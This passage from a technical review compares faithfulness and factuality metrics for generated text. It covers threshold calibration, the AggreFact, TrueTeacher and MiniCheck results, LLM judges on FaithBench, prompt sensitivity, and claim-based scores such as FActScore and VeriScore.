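A metric can have a perfect ROC AUC on each of two datasets even if no single threshold can filter both correctly. Suppose consistent texts score 0.8 and inconsistent ones 0.6 on one dataset, but 0.4 and 0.2 on another. ROC AUC is 1 on both, but a threshold of 0.7, which is perfect for the first dataset, rejects every text in the second.

Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, measured how much this matters on nine of the TRUE datasets. For each dataset in turn, he used the labels of the other eight to fit a curve that converts a metric's score $m$ into a probability of consistency:

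$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 m)}}$$

Texts with $p$ above 0.5 counted as consistent. The table gives results averaged across the datasets. The kappa between predictions and labels is the highest obtained from three ways of choosing the threshold.

| | ROC AUC × 100 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5 | 74.0% | 0.41 |
| SummaC-ZS | 81.4 | 73.6% | 0.35 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 75.0% | 0.41 |
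| SummaC-Conv | 80.0 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| BERTScore | 71.4 | 58.9% | 0.19 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 | 63.3% | 0.23 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 55.4% | 0.15 |

Q² rises from third place by ROC AUC to first by accuracy, though the difference is small and Q² and ANLI have the same kappa. BERTScore's fall is more serious. On SummEval, its ROC AUC was 77.2 but its accuracy was only 21.3%, because the threshold from the other datasets led it to reject nearly all the summaries, although 82% of the summaries are consistent.

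Plain accuracy can also make a metric look better than it is. On the XSum data from Maynez and colleagues, BLEU had a ROC AUC of 49.3, no better than guessing, yet its accuracy of 89.8% was the second highest of the 11 metrics. It had apparently labeled every summary inconsistent, which was correct for 89.8% of them. Always choosing the more common label in each dataset would give an average accuracy of about 65%, higher than seven of the 11 metrics achieved.

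Labels from the same dataset help weak metrics most. When Opitz fitted the curve on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, average accuracy rose by 12 points for BERTScore but by only four for Q² and two for ANLI. A strong metric is therefore safer to use on unlabelled text, though a kappa of 0.41 is modest.

Newer metrics have the same problem. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared two of the best checkers of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a smaller model built for the task. Across 14 datasets, their average balanced accuracy was almost the same (76.2% and 77.4%). But on five of the datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. On a collection of expert questions and answers, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while for Bespoke-MiniCheck the two rates were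 nearly swapped.

The best threshold also depends on what the user wants to know. Godbole and Jia used labelled output from one language model to set a threshold for Bespoke-MiniCheck, then used it to estimate how often five other models made unsupported claims. The table shows how far off the estimates were on average, in percentage points.

| | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the known error rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
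|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made every estimate of the error rate worse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, but it flags 40 + 190 = 230 claims, which gives an estimated error rate of 23% when the true rate is 5%.

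### Which rankings are stable

FEQA's poor performance is one of the more reliable findings. Its correlations were close to zero on FRANK and on the real summaries in GO FIGURE, and it had the lowest average of the published faithfulness metrics in the SummaC benchmark. Its one good result was on the FRANK part of SummaC, and that result is the most open to confounding.

Q², ANLI and SummaC also outperform older metrics fairly consistently. They stayed ahead when Opitz replaced ROC AUC with accuracy or kappa, and SummaC also led on its developers' own benchmark. But these results are not independent, because Opitz reused the TRUE data, and TRUE shares three datasets with the SummaC benchmark. The ranking of the leaders changes with the dataset and the statistic.

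The rankings of FactCC and BERTScore vary between comparisons. FactCC was among the best metrics on FRANK, but on TRUE it averaged 66.7, below ROUGE-L's 69.2. BERTScore's results depend on whether it compares a summary with the article or with a reference summary, and on whether the test evaluates single summaries or whole systems.

None of the comparisons settles whether entailment or question answering is the better approach. The question-answering metrics FEQA and QAGS did badly, but Q² and QAFactEval, which use the same basic method with stronger components, were among the best. A fairer test would give both approaches models of the same size and the same training data.

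## Do the metrics still work on text written by large language models?

The comparisons so far tested metrics on output from summarisers and dialogue systems that chat models have replaced. Most of the metrics from 2020 and 2021 are less accurate on newer text. Researchers have since trained small checkers on examples that a large language model wrote or labelled, and have also prompted large models to check text directly. The best systems of late 2026 reach a balanced accuracy of about 80% on the most widely used benchmark, only a few points above GPT-4's 2024 score.

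### Older summarisers made the metrics look better

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) merged nine labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The "old" group comes from networks that predate the Transformer, such as the pointer-generator, the middle group from early Transformers such as BERTSum, and the recent group from BART, PEGASUS and T5. Old systems wrote 73% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries, so they dominate any overall average.

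The table shows balanced accuracy for six of the nine metrics, with a separate threshold for each dataset and age group of summarization systems. The "ChatGPT" metric prompts the model for a yes-or-no verdict. DAE has no score for older XSum systems because it was trained on their summaries.

| | CNN/DailyMail, old | CNN/DailyMail, recent | XSum, old | XSum, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
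| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT | 74.3% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 62.6% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 59.4% | | 73.1% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 63.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

On CNN/DailyMail, every metric did worse on the recent summaries. Tang and colleagues put the average fall at about 10%, and a plain average over all nine metrics gives a fall of nearly 13 points. They attribute the fall to older systems making obvious errors, such as repetition, that are easier to detect.

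Much of the apparent progress from older to newer metrics also disappears. QAFactEval beats the earlier QuestEval by 15 points on old CNN/DailyMail summaries but trails it by two on recent ones. SummaC-Conv's lead over QuestEval shrinks from 14 points to seven. On XSum, the metrics did not generally get worse, and DAE did best on the recent summaries, probably because it had learned from human-labelled XSum output.

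The ranking of the metrics on recent summaries is also unstable. With one threshold for all the recent CNN/DailyMail summaries, QuestEval scored 70.2% and SummaC-Conv 61.0%, which reverses their order.

AggreFact contains no summaries by chat models. Tang and colleagues left those for later work, but they cite a 2022 study in which existing metrics could not reliably detect errors in GPT-3's summaries.

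### From rule-made errors to labels from a large model

Goyal and Durrett found that the rule-generated errors used to train FactCC did not resemble real errors on XSum. Human labels were expensive, but by 2023 a large language model could supply the labels instead.

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, trained five sizes of T5 to write XSum-style summaries and ran them on CNN/DailyMail articles. They asked FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, whether each summary was consistent with its article. This produced about 1.4 million labelled examples, with errors the T5 models had actually made. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as inconsistent, and 14% of the largest model's.

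Gekhman and colleagues used the examples to train a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. When trained on the ANLI entailment data alone, the model had an average ROC AUC of 82.7 (out of 100) on the five summarisation datasets in *TRUE*. Adding the new examples raised this to 87.8. FLAN-PaLM itself, about 50 times larger, scored 84.9. They suggest that the smaller model gained from specialising in one task and from training on text similar to the test summaries.

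They also compared types of training data, using 100,000 examples of each, with articles only from CNN/DailyMail. The figures are ROC AUC × 100 for the 11-billion-parameter T5.

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactCC-style errors only | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| FactCC-style errors and ANLI | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| TrueTeacher only | 86.2 | 85.7 |
| TrueTeacher and ANLI | 87.9 | 86.0 |

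Training examples with rule-made errors helped on CNN/DailyMail when combined with ANLI, but hurt on XSum. TrueTeacher's examples helped on both. Gekhman and colleagues treat the XSum tests as a new domain. The articles were new, but the summarisers that wrote TrueTeacher's training examples had learned from XSum, so the style of summary was familiar and the test was easier than it looks.

### How MiniCheck builds its examples

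*MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, uses a large model to write and label the training texts. It targets two weaknesses of earlier checkers, which miss one false part of a mostly true sentence and perform poorly when the support is spread over several sentences.

In one example, a generated summary of a broadcast interview says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview disagrees only about labour and says, "Weather, I understand". One of the four facts in the summary sentence is therefore unsupported.

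One method starts from a claim that a person wrote, and generates documents to match it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination. Suppose the fact is that a museum opened in 1990. The sentences might say that the museum opened in the same year as the airport, and that the airport opened in 1990.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document and the claim form a supported example.
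4. GPT-4 writes another version of the document without one of the sentences. If a further check by GPT-4 finds that the remaining sentence and the other facts do not imply the missing fact, the result is an unsupported example.
5. Combining some of the facts into shorter claims produces more examples. If the museum also has free entry, the document without the airport's opening date still supports that part.

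Because of the last step, the same claim appears with some documents that support it and some that do not, so a model can't learn to label such claims from their wording alone.

The other method starts from real documents, which makes the training texts more natural. It divides each document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence. The method then deletes sentences from each chunk one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also pairs each summary with the other two chunks. Tang, Laban and Durrett assume that the original one-sentence summaries are faithful because the chunks are short.

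The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The best MiniCheck model is a Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters, trained on these examples and 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI.

### MiniCheck compared with GPT-4

Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled a test set, LLM-AggreFact, from ten datasets with human labels. Two are the recent parts of AggreFact. Most of the others contain text written by large language models, including summaries of meetings and interviews and answers to search queries. The systems classify each claim as supported or unsupported, without a threshold tuned for each dataset. The table gives their average balanced accuracy and the cost of checking the roughly 13,000 test claims.

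| | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 1.4 billion | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| DAE | 110 million | 64.9% | $0.26 |
| SummaC-Conv | 60 million | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI | 770 million | 61.4% | $0.24 |

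MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. The training data mattered, since the same Flan-T5 model scored 13 points lower when trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples (last row). AlignScore, a 2023 checker trained on 4.7 million examples from several text-matching tasks, also improved by about two points when Tang, Laban and Durrett trained it further on their 14,000 examples.

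The metrics of 2020 and 2021 scored between 62% and 68% with a fixed threshold, which could have put them at a disadvantage. *MiniCheck* reports similar results when each system's threshold was tuned for each dataset.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to check a text against a source. The prompt contains the source, the text and a rule for deciding. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tells the judge to use only the supplied evidence. The judge must call a claim unsupported if any materially important part is missing, contradicted, overstated or embellished, or has a wrong number or date. This is the strict rule, under which true additions count as errors.

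Such details can bias a comparison. In an audit before publication, Do Rosario and Atef noticed that they had told only one of their two systems that a wrong name makes a claim unsupported. They corrected the prompt and repeated the runs.

The judge's output may be a single label, a score, or some reasoning followed by a verdict. Tang and colleagues tried four published ChatGPT prompts on recent CNN/DailyMail summaries. The prompt that asked for a direct yes or no had a balanced accuracy of 66.2%, while the one that asked for reasoning first had 49.7%. The prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 100 had 48.0%, and the one that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 had 55.8%. The prompts also differed in wording, so the results don't isolate the effect of the output format.

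A user may also have to combine several verdicts. If the judge checks each sentence separately, the whole text usually counts as unfaithful if any sentence is unsupported. Other designs take a majority vote over different models, partly because a judge may score its own writing too highly.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with trained checkers on four sets of summaries. One set, AggreFact, has summaries from BART, PEGASUS and T5, and the other three have summaries from large language models. HHEM is a detector from Vectara, where most of the team worked. Bespoke-MiniCheck is a larger successor to MiniCheck. Each system checked whole summaries, and the figures are balanced accuracy.

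| | AggreFact (recent) | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
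| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

Most of the trained checkers did much worse on summaries written by language models than on AggreFact. TrueTeacher, the best metric on *TRUE*'s summarisation data two years earlier, fell to 62% on RAGTruth and 57% on TofuEval. Bespoke-MiniCheck and GPT-4o were about as accurate on these summaries as on AggreFact. The small models did worse partly because they checked whole summaries at once. Splitting the summaries into single claims raised the average scores of AlignScore and the smaller MiniCheck by six or seven points, but did not help TrueTeacher.

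### What FaithBench's 50% means

FaithBench was hard for every system in that comparison. Bao and colleagues tested 12 detectors on its first version, which had 660 summaries, and got balanced accuracies from 44.9% for GPT-3.5 to 57.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. According to the preprint's abstract, even the best detectors have accuracies near 50%, while the published abstract has "most" in place of "even the best".

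These figures depend on how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries. They ran five detectors on summaries by ten models and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Selecting for disagreement pushes accuracy towards 50%. Suppose that two detectors are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. They will disagree on 18% of texts, and exactly one of them will be right on each of those texts. On a test made up only of those texts, each detector would score 50%, no better than guessing.

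The five detectors used for the selection averaged 51.5%, about what this effect would produce. The other seven averaged 53.7%, which is better evidence that the summaries are difficult, since the selection did not depend on their outputs. But several of them are other versions of HHEM or GPT and may make the same mistakes. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for challenging samples. GPT-4o's 85% on RAGTruth is probably a better guide to its accuracy on ordinary summaries.

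The disputed labels also lower the scores. When Tamber and colleagues dropped the "questionable" and "benign" summaries and kept only clear cases, GPT-4o scored 62.5% with a similar prompt, up from 56.3%. The best score on these cases without human examples was 68.8%, from o3-mini with a different prompt.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues then gave the judge human annotations as a guide. For each FaithBench summary, their method, FaithJudge, provides the other nine summaries of the same article, with the hallucinated passages that people marked and the labels they chose. The judge therefore has examples of which details of the article other models got wrong.

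With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0%, about 15 points above the best result without examples. o3-mini flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. GPT-4o reached 79.5% and the open model Llama 3.3 reached 77.5%. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, stayed at 61%. A majority vote that included o3-mini scored 80.2%, lower than o3-mini alone.

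Some of the improvement may come from learning the annotators' standards, since a judge that sees nine of their decisions can imitate how strict they were. That would still help the judge reproduce human rankings. Among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, FaithJudge put six in a different order from the human annotations, compared with 16 for Vectara's leaderboard, which uses HHEM.

Even with the examples, the judge was inconsistent on summaries with benign additions, passing 50 and flagging 34. The method also works only for articles that already have annotated summaries, so it suits a fixed benchmark for testing new models but not a company checking summaries of its own documents.

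### Rewording the prompt and altering the answer

A reliable judge should give the same verdict when someone rewords its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took a set of published judge prompts and wrote four paraphrases of each, and three annotators checked that all the versions described the same task. The researchers then used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistent each of five models' verdicts were across the original prompt and its four paraphrases.

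Kappa averaged only 0.40 across all tasks when the instructions were reworded. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The most stable task was groundedness, which measures how well an answer follows from supplied evidence, with an average kappa of 0.69. Even on that task, the models ranged from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5.

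The groundedness judges used a five-point scale, and Fleiss' kappa counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. Yes-or-no verdicts might therefore be more stable than the kappa of 0.69 suggests. A stable judge can still be inaccurate, because it can repeat the same mistake under every wording of the prompt. Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts from several prompts improved consistency. A selective version kept 86% of the benefit of using all five prompts and cost about twice as much to run as a single prompt.

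In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. They took 100 questions with correct answers, paraphrased each answer, and had a language model add errors in four steps. One correct answer dates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776. The first altered version moves the date to August 5, the next changes the year to 1781, and the last describes the colonies as escaping Spanish rule.

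Six open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters acted as judges. The Pearson correlation between the step number and the judge's score was between −0.62 and −0.74, where −1 would be ideal. Methods that split the answer into claims and checked each one had correlations of −0.82 to −0.87. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that such methods track errors better than judges do.

This test favours claim-splitting, because each step changes more of the facts and a claim-splitting score is roughly the share of facts that are correct. A judge may reasonably give a low score after one serious error, which leaves little room to lower the score as more facts are changed. The judges also compared each answer with a correct answer, not with a source document. The experiments are from 2025 and included no frontier model as a judge, so they show little about the best judges of 2026.

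### Frontier models as judges in 2026

Do Rosario and Atef tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. They compared it with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each allowed answer and generates no text.

| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
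| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |

Jev and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Jev lets through many more unsupported claims. GPT-6 Astra is therefore the safer choice for a filter meant to stop hallucinations, though at low effort it costs 187 times as much. Running Jev first and sending GPT-6 Astra only the uncertain claims scored 74.1% for $2.92 per thousand, but sending it the same share of claims chosen at random worked equally well.

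GPT-6 Astra can probably do better than its 74%, which is close to GPT-4's 75.3% from 2024. The sample has only 45 claims from each dataset, so the 95% confidence interval for the low-effort result runs from 68.8% to 78.8%. The same version of Jev scores 78.7% on the full test set, five points more than on this sample, so the sample or the setup was evidently harder. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra not to write out its reasoning, and at low effort it used no hidden reasoning for most claims.

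*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a higher figure for an unnamed frontier model, which had a balanced accuracy of 79.6% on 2,992 test claims when used alone. The paper's own system, which combines that model with two decision models, scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference well within sampling error. On all 29,320 test claims, the combined system scored 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard, nimble-v4-max.

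The full test set is larger than in 2024 because it now includes RAGTruth. The table leaves that dataset out so that the results can be compared with the original ones. It shows six of the ten original datasets and the average of all ten.

| | GPT-4 (2024) | MiniCheck (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail | 66.7% | 69.9% | 67.6% |
| AggreFact, XSum | 76.5% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
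| ClaimVerify (search-engine answers) | 67.6% | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 80.4% | 72.2% | 87.1% |
| LFQA (long answers) | 83.1% | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 59.2% | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| **Average of ten** | **75.3%** | **74.7%** | **78.4%** |

In two and a half years, the best average score has risen to about three points above GPT-4's. Most of the gain came from a few datasets. Scores hardly changed on ExpertQA, where the six leading single models all score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Because such different systems score so similarly, the labels or the supplied evidence are more likely to be limiting the scores than the models are. Nobody has relabelled ExpertQA to check, so these scores can't show how accurate the best models are.

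The benchmark's component datasets also date from 2024 or earlier, so it contains no text by the models people use now. According to Do Rosario and Atef, current models may also have seen the test claims in training, since the data has been public for years.

Older metrics are still in use. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) reports that its method raised BART's AlignScore on FaithBench from 88.9 to 93.9 and its FactCC score from 80.1 to 89.3. AlignScore barely beat guessing on FaithBench in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, so a five-point rise is weak evidence that the summaries became more faithful.

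## Can the metrics be used when an answer has no source document?

Nearly all the metrics so far compare a text with a supplied source. When a user asks a chatbot who Marie Curie was, there is no source, and the model answers from what it retained from training. The usual solution is to split the answer into claims and then look for evidence in Wikipedia or through a web search. The resulting score is the share of the answer that the chosen evidence supports. It is a proxy for factuality and does not measure faithfulness to a document.

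### From an answer to a list of claims

Suppose the chatbot replies that Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. It adds that she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1911, discovered polonium and radium, had two sons and died in Paris. The check works as follows:

1. Split the answer into single claims. This one has ten: two professions, a birthplace, a birth year, two prizes, two elements, the sons and the place of death.
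2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Had two sons" becomes "Marie Curie had two sons".
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim.
4. Ask an entailment model or an LLM judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total. Curie had two daughters and died in the French Alps, so the evidence supports eight claims out of ten, and the score is 0.8.

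This share is the answer's factual precision, and it depends on how finely the first step splits the text. If the two professions count as one claim, the birth details as another, and the two elements as a third, the same answer has seven claims, of which five are supported, and its score falls to 0.71.

### FActScore

The first full statement of the method came from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. For an answer $y$ with the list of claims $\mathcal{A}_y$ and a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, the score is

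$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

A system's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it does not refuse to answer. Min and colleagues call the claims atomic facts, meaning short sentences with one piece of information each. They scored these instead of whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

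The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the test and Wikipedia as the source because they roughly meet these conditions.

FActScore tested three systems of the time on biographies of 183 people, with paid annotators checking every fact. The score was the percentage of facts judged correct: 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Facts unrelated to the person stayed in the total, which lowered the score. ChatGPT scored 80% on the people mentioned most often in training text and 16% on those mentioned least often. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography.

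The annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions. The table compares three of them with the human scores.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT as judge, without evidence | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT as judge, with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA as judge, with passages and a second check on word probabilities | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

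Without evidence, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the facts in its own biographies and ranked itself above PerplexityAI. When given Wikipedia passages, it correctly ranked PerplexityAI higher. The paper's reported error of less than two points holds only if the user picks the best judge for each system, because the LLaMA version was ten points off for PerplexityAI. A close average can also hide mistakes on single facts. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than LLaMA did, but its mistakes mostly went in one direction, so they didn't cancel out in the average as LLaMA's did.

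### SAFE and VeriScore

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it as replacing Wikipedia with web searches, using queries that a language model writes for each claim. SAFE also rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, then drops any claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE, like FActScore, extracts too many claims. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better", and it split one sentence about a museum on Napoleon into four overlapping claims. Its relevance check also removed some claims worth checking. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It processes each sentence together with its neighbours, so it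 can replace pronouns during extraction, without a separate rewriting step.

Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. But Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save money, and that check might have removed some of the trivial claims.

VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and gives the judge the titles and short extracts of up to ten results. When people judged 320 claims, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted, and 42% for which the search results were inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so a precision of 55% does not mean that 45% of the claims are false.

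### Short answers and recall

If the chatbot had replied only that Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw, both claims would be supported and its precision would be 1.0. The longer answer, with eight correct facts, gets 0.8. A system can therefore raise its precision by leaving out claims it is unsure of, or by saying very little.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared six models. The one with the highest precision on biographies (37%) wrote only about one short sentence per person, with 0.4 supported claims on average.

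SAFE and VeriScore deal with this by adding recall, which measures whether the answer contains enough. If $S$ is the number of supported claims, $P$ is the precision and $K$ is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have, then

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

With $K = 10$, the two-claim answer has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, while the ten-claim answer scores 0.8 on both. With $K = 20$, the two F1 scores drop to 0.18 and 0.53.

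The choice of $K$ is somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models in the comparison. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims, a lower target. Either way, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. The formula also favours long answers, even when the question needs only a short one.

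### Which facts are missing

A target number can't show what an answer left out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England in which every statement is supported. It covers how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Adding trivia about her would raise $R_K$ as much as adding the missing explanation.

Where a correct answer is available, a tool called RAGAS splits that answer into claims as well and checks how many of them the response covers, as Gharsallah and colleagues explain. For questions without one, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build a list of expected facts from documents retrieved for the question. A language model rates each fact $f_k$ from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). After rescaling both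 ratings to run from 0 to 1, as $\tilde{r}_k$ and $\tilde{s}_k$, they calculate

$$\text{imp}(f_k) = \alpha \tilde{r}_k + \beta \tilde{s}_k, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{k \text{ covered}} \text{imp}(f_k)}{\sum_{k} \text{imp}(f_k)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. Suppose both are 1 and the list for Mary I has three facts: that she reigned from 1553 (rated 5 and 5), that Parliament restored her to the succession (4 and 4), and that she played the virginals, a keyboard instrument (2 and 2). Their weights are 2, 1.5 and 0.5. An answer that omits the succession has a weighted recall of 0.63, and one that omits the virginals has 0.88. Unweighted recall would be 0.67 for both.

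Jafari and colleagues tested six small or older models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, on three sets of questions. The models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Every model had higher precision than recall on biographies, where precision was 6% to 14% and recall 3% to 11%, and on a set of mixed instructions. But on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

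### What carries over from the earlier metrics

The support test is the same task that entailment metrics and LLM judges perform on summaries, so it makes the same kinds of errors. Min and colleagues also tried the question-answering approach, but it worked less well than asking directly whether the fact was true, because they could not control which questions the model wrote.

Choosing what unit to check is also an old problem. DAE checked single grammatical relations in 2020, and *TriQua* (2026) breaks claims into components. Checking smaller units can locate errors more precisely, but according to the *TriQua* paper, checking every component can be so strict that it rejects correct claims.

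Language models now split text into claims fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), a metric for answers to veterinary questions, reports that a hand check of 120 passages found problems in 11, such as a slightly changed meaning or an unresolved pronoun. Correcting them changed the scores of those passages by only 0.07 on average. But the claims often differ between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers.

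### Finding evidence and trusting it

A metric checks a summary against the document it summarizes. When an answer has no source document, the metric has to find the evidence first, and a failed search makes a true claim look false. In the DialFact experiments of 2021, accuracy on dialogue dropped sharply when the evidence came from a search.

In a test of long answers, Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

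This may explain a difference between two of the 2026 papers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a precision of 35% on biographies in the tests by Amatya and colleagues, but only 8% in those by Jafari and colleagues. The tests used biographies of different people, and they also used different evidence. Amatya and colleagues searched the web for every claim, whereas Jafari and colleagues retrieved one set of documents per question, which could easily lack a true detail. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often Llama is right.

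Two of the researchers in the audit by Amatya and colleagues also labelled 300 claims by hand. They agreed on only 78% of them, with a kappa of 0.50, and both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low.

Evidence can also be wrong or contradictory. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts in PerplexityAI's biographies that annotators had marked as unsupported. In one case, a table in a Wikipedia article listed a single award that a film producer had won as a debut director, while the article's text mentioned several. Five others were subjective statements, such as praise copied from a journalist. Seven were errors that annotators could find only by reading whole pages, often because a page left out something that it should have included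 if it were true.

Some claims can be checked in principle, but a search cannot settle them. Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Other claims connect several facts. For example, a search can confirm a fighter's championship win and reputation without confirming that the win "solidified" the reputation.

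VeriScore also gives credit for true statements that do not address the question. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter these out, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. These drops are upper limits, because only about 55% of the claims the filter removed were in fact irrelevant.

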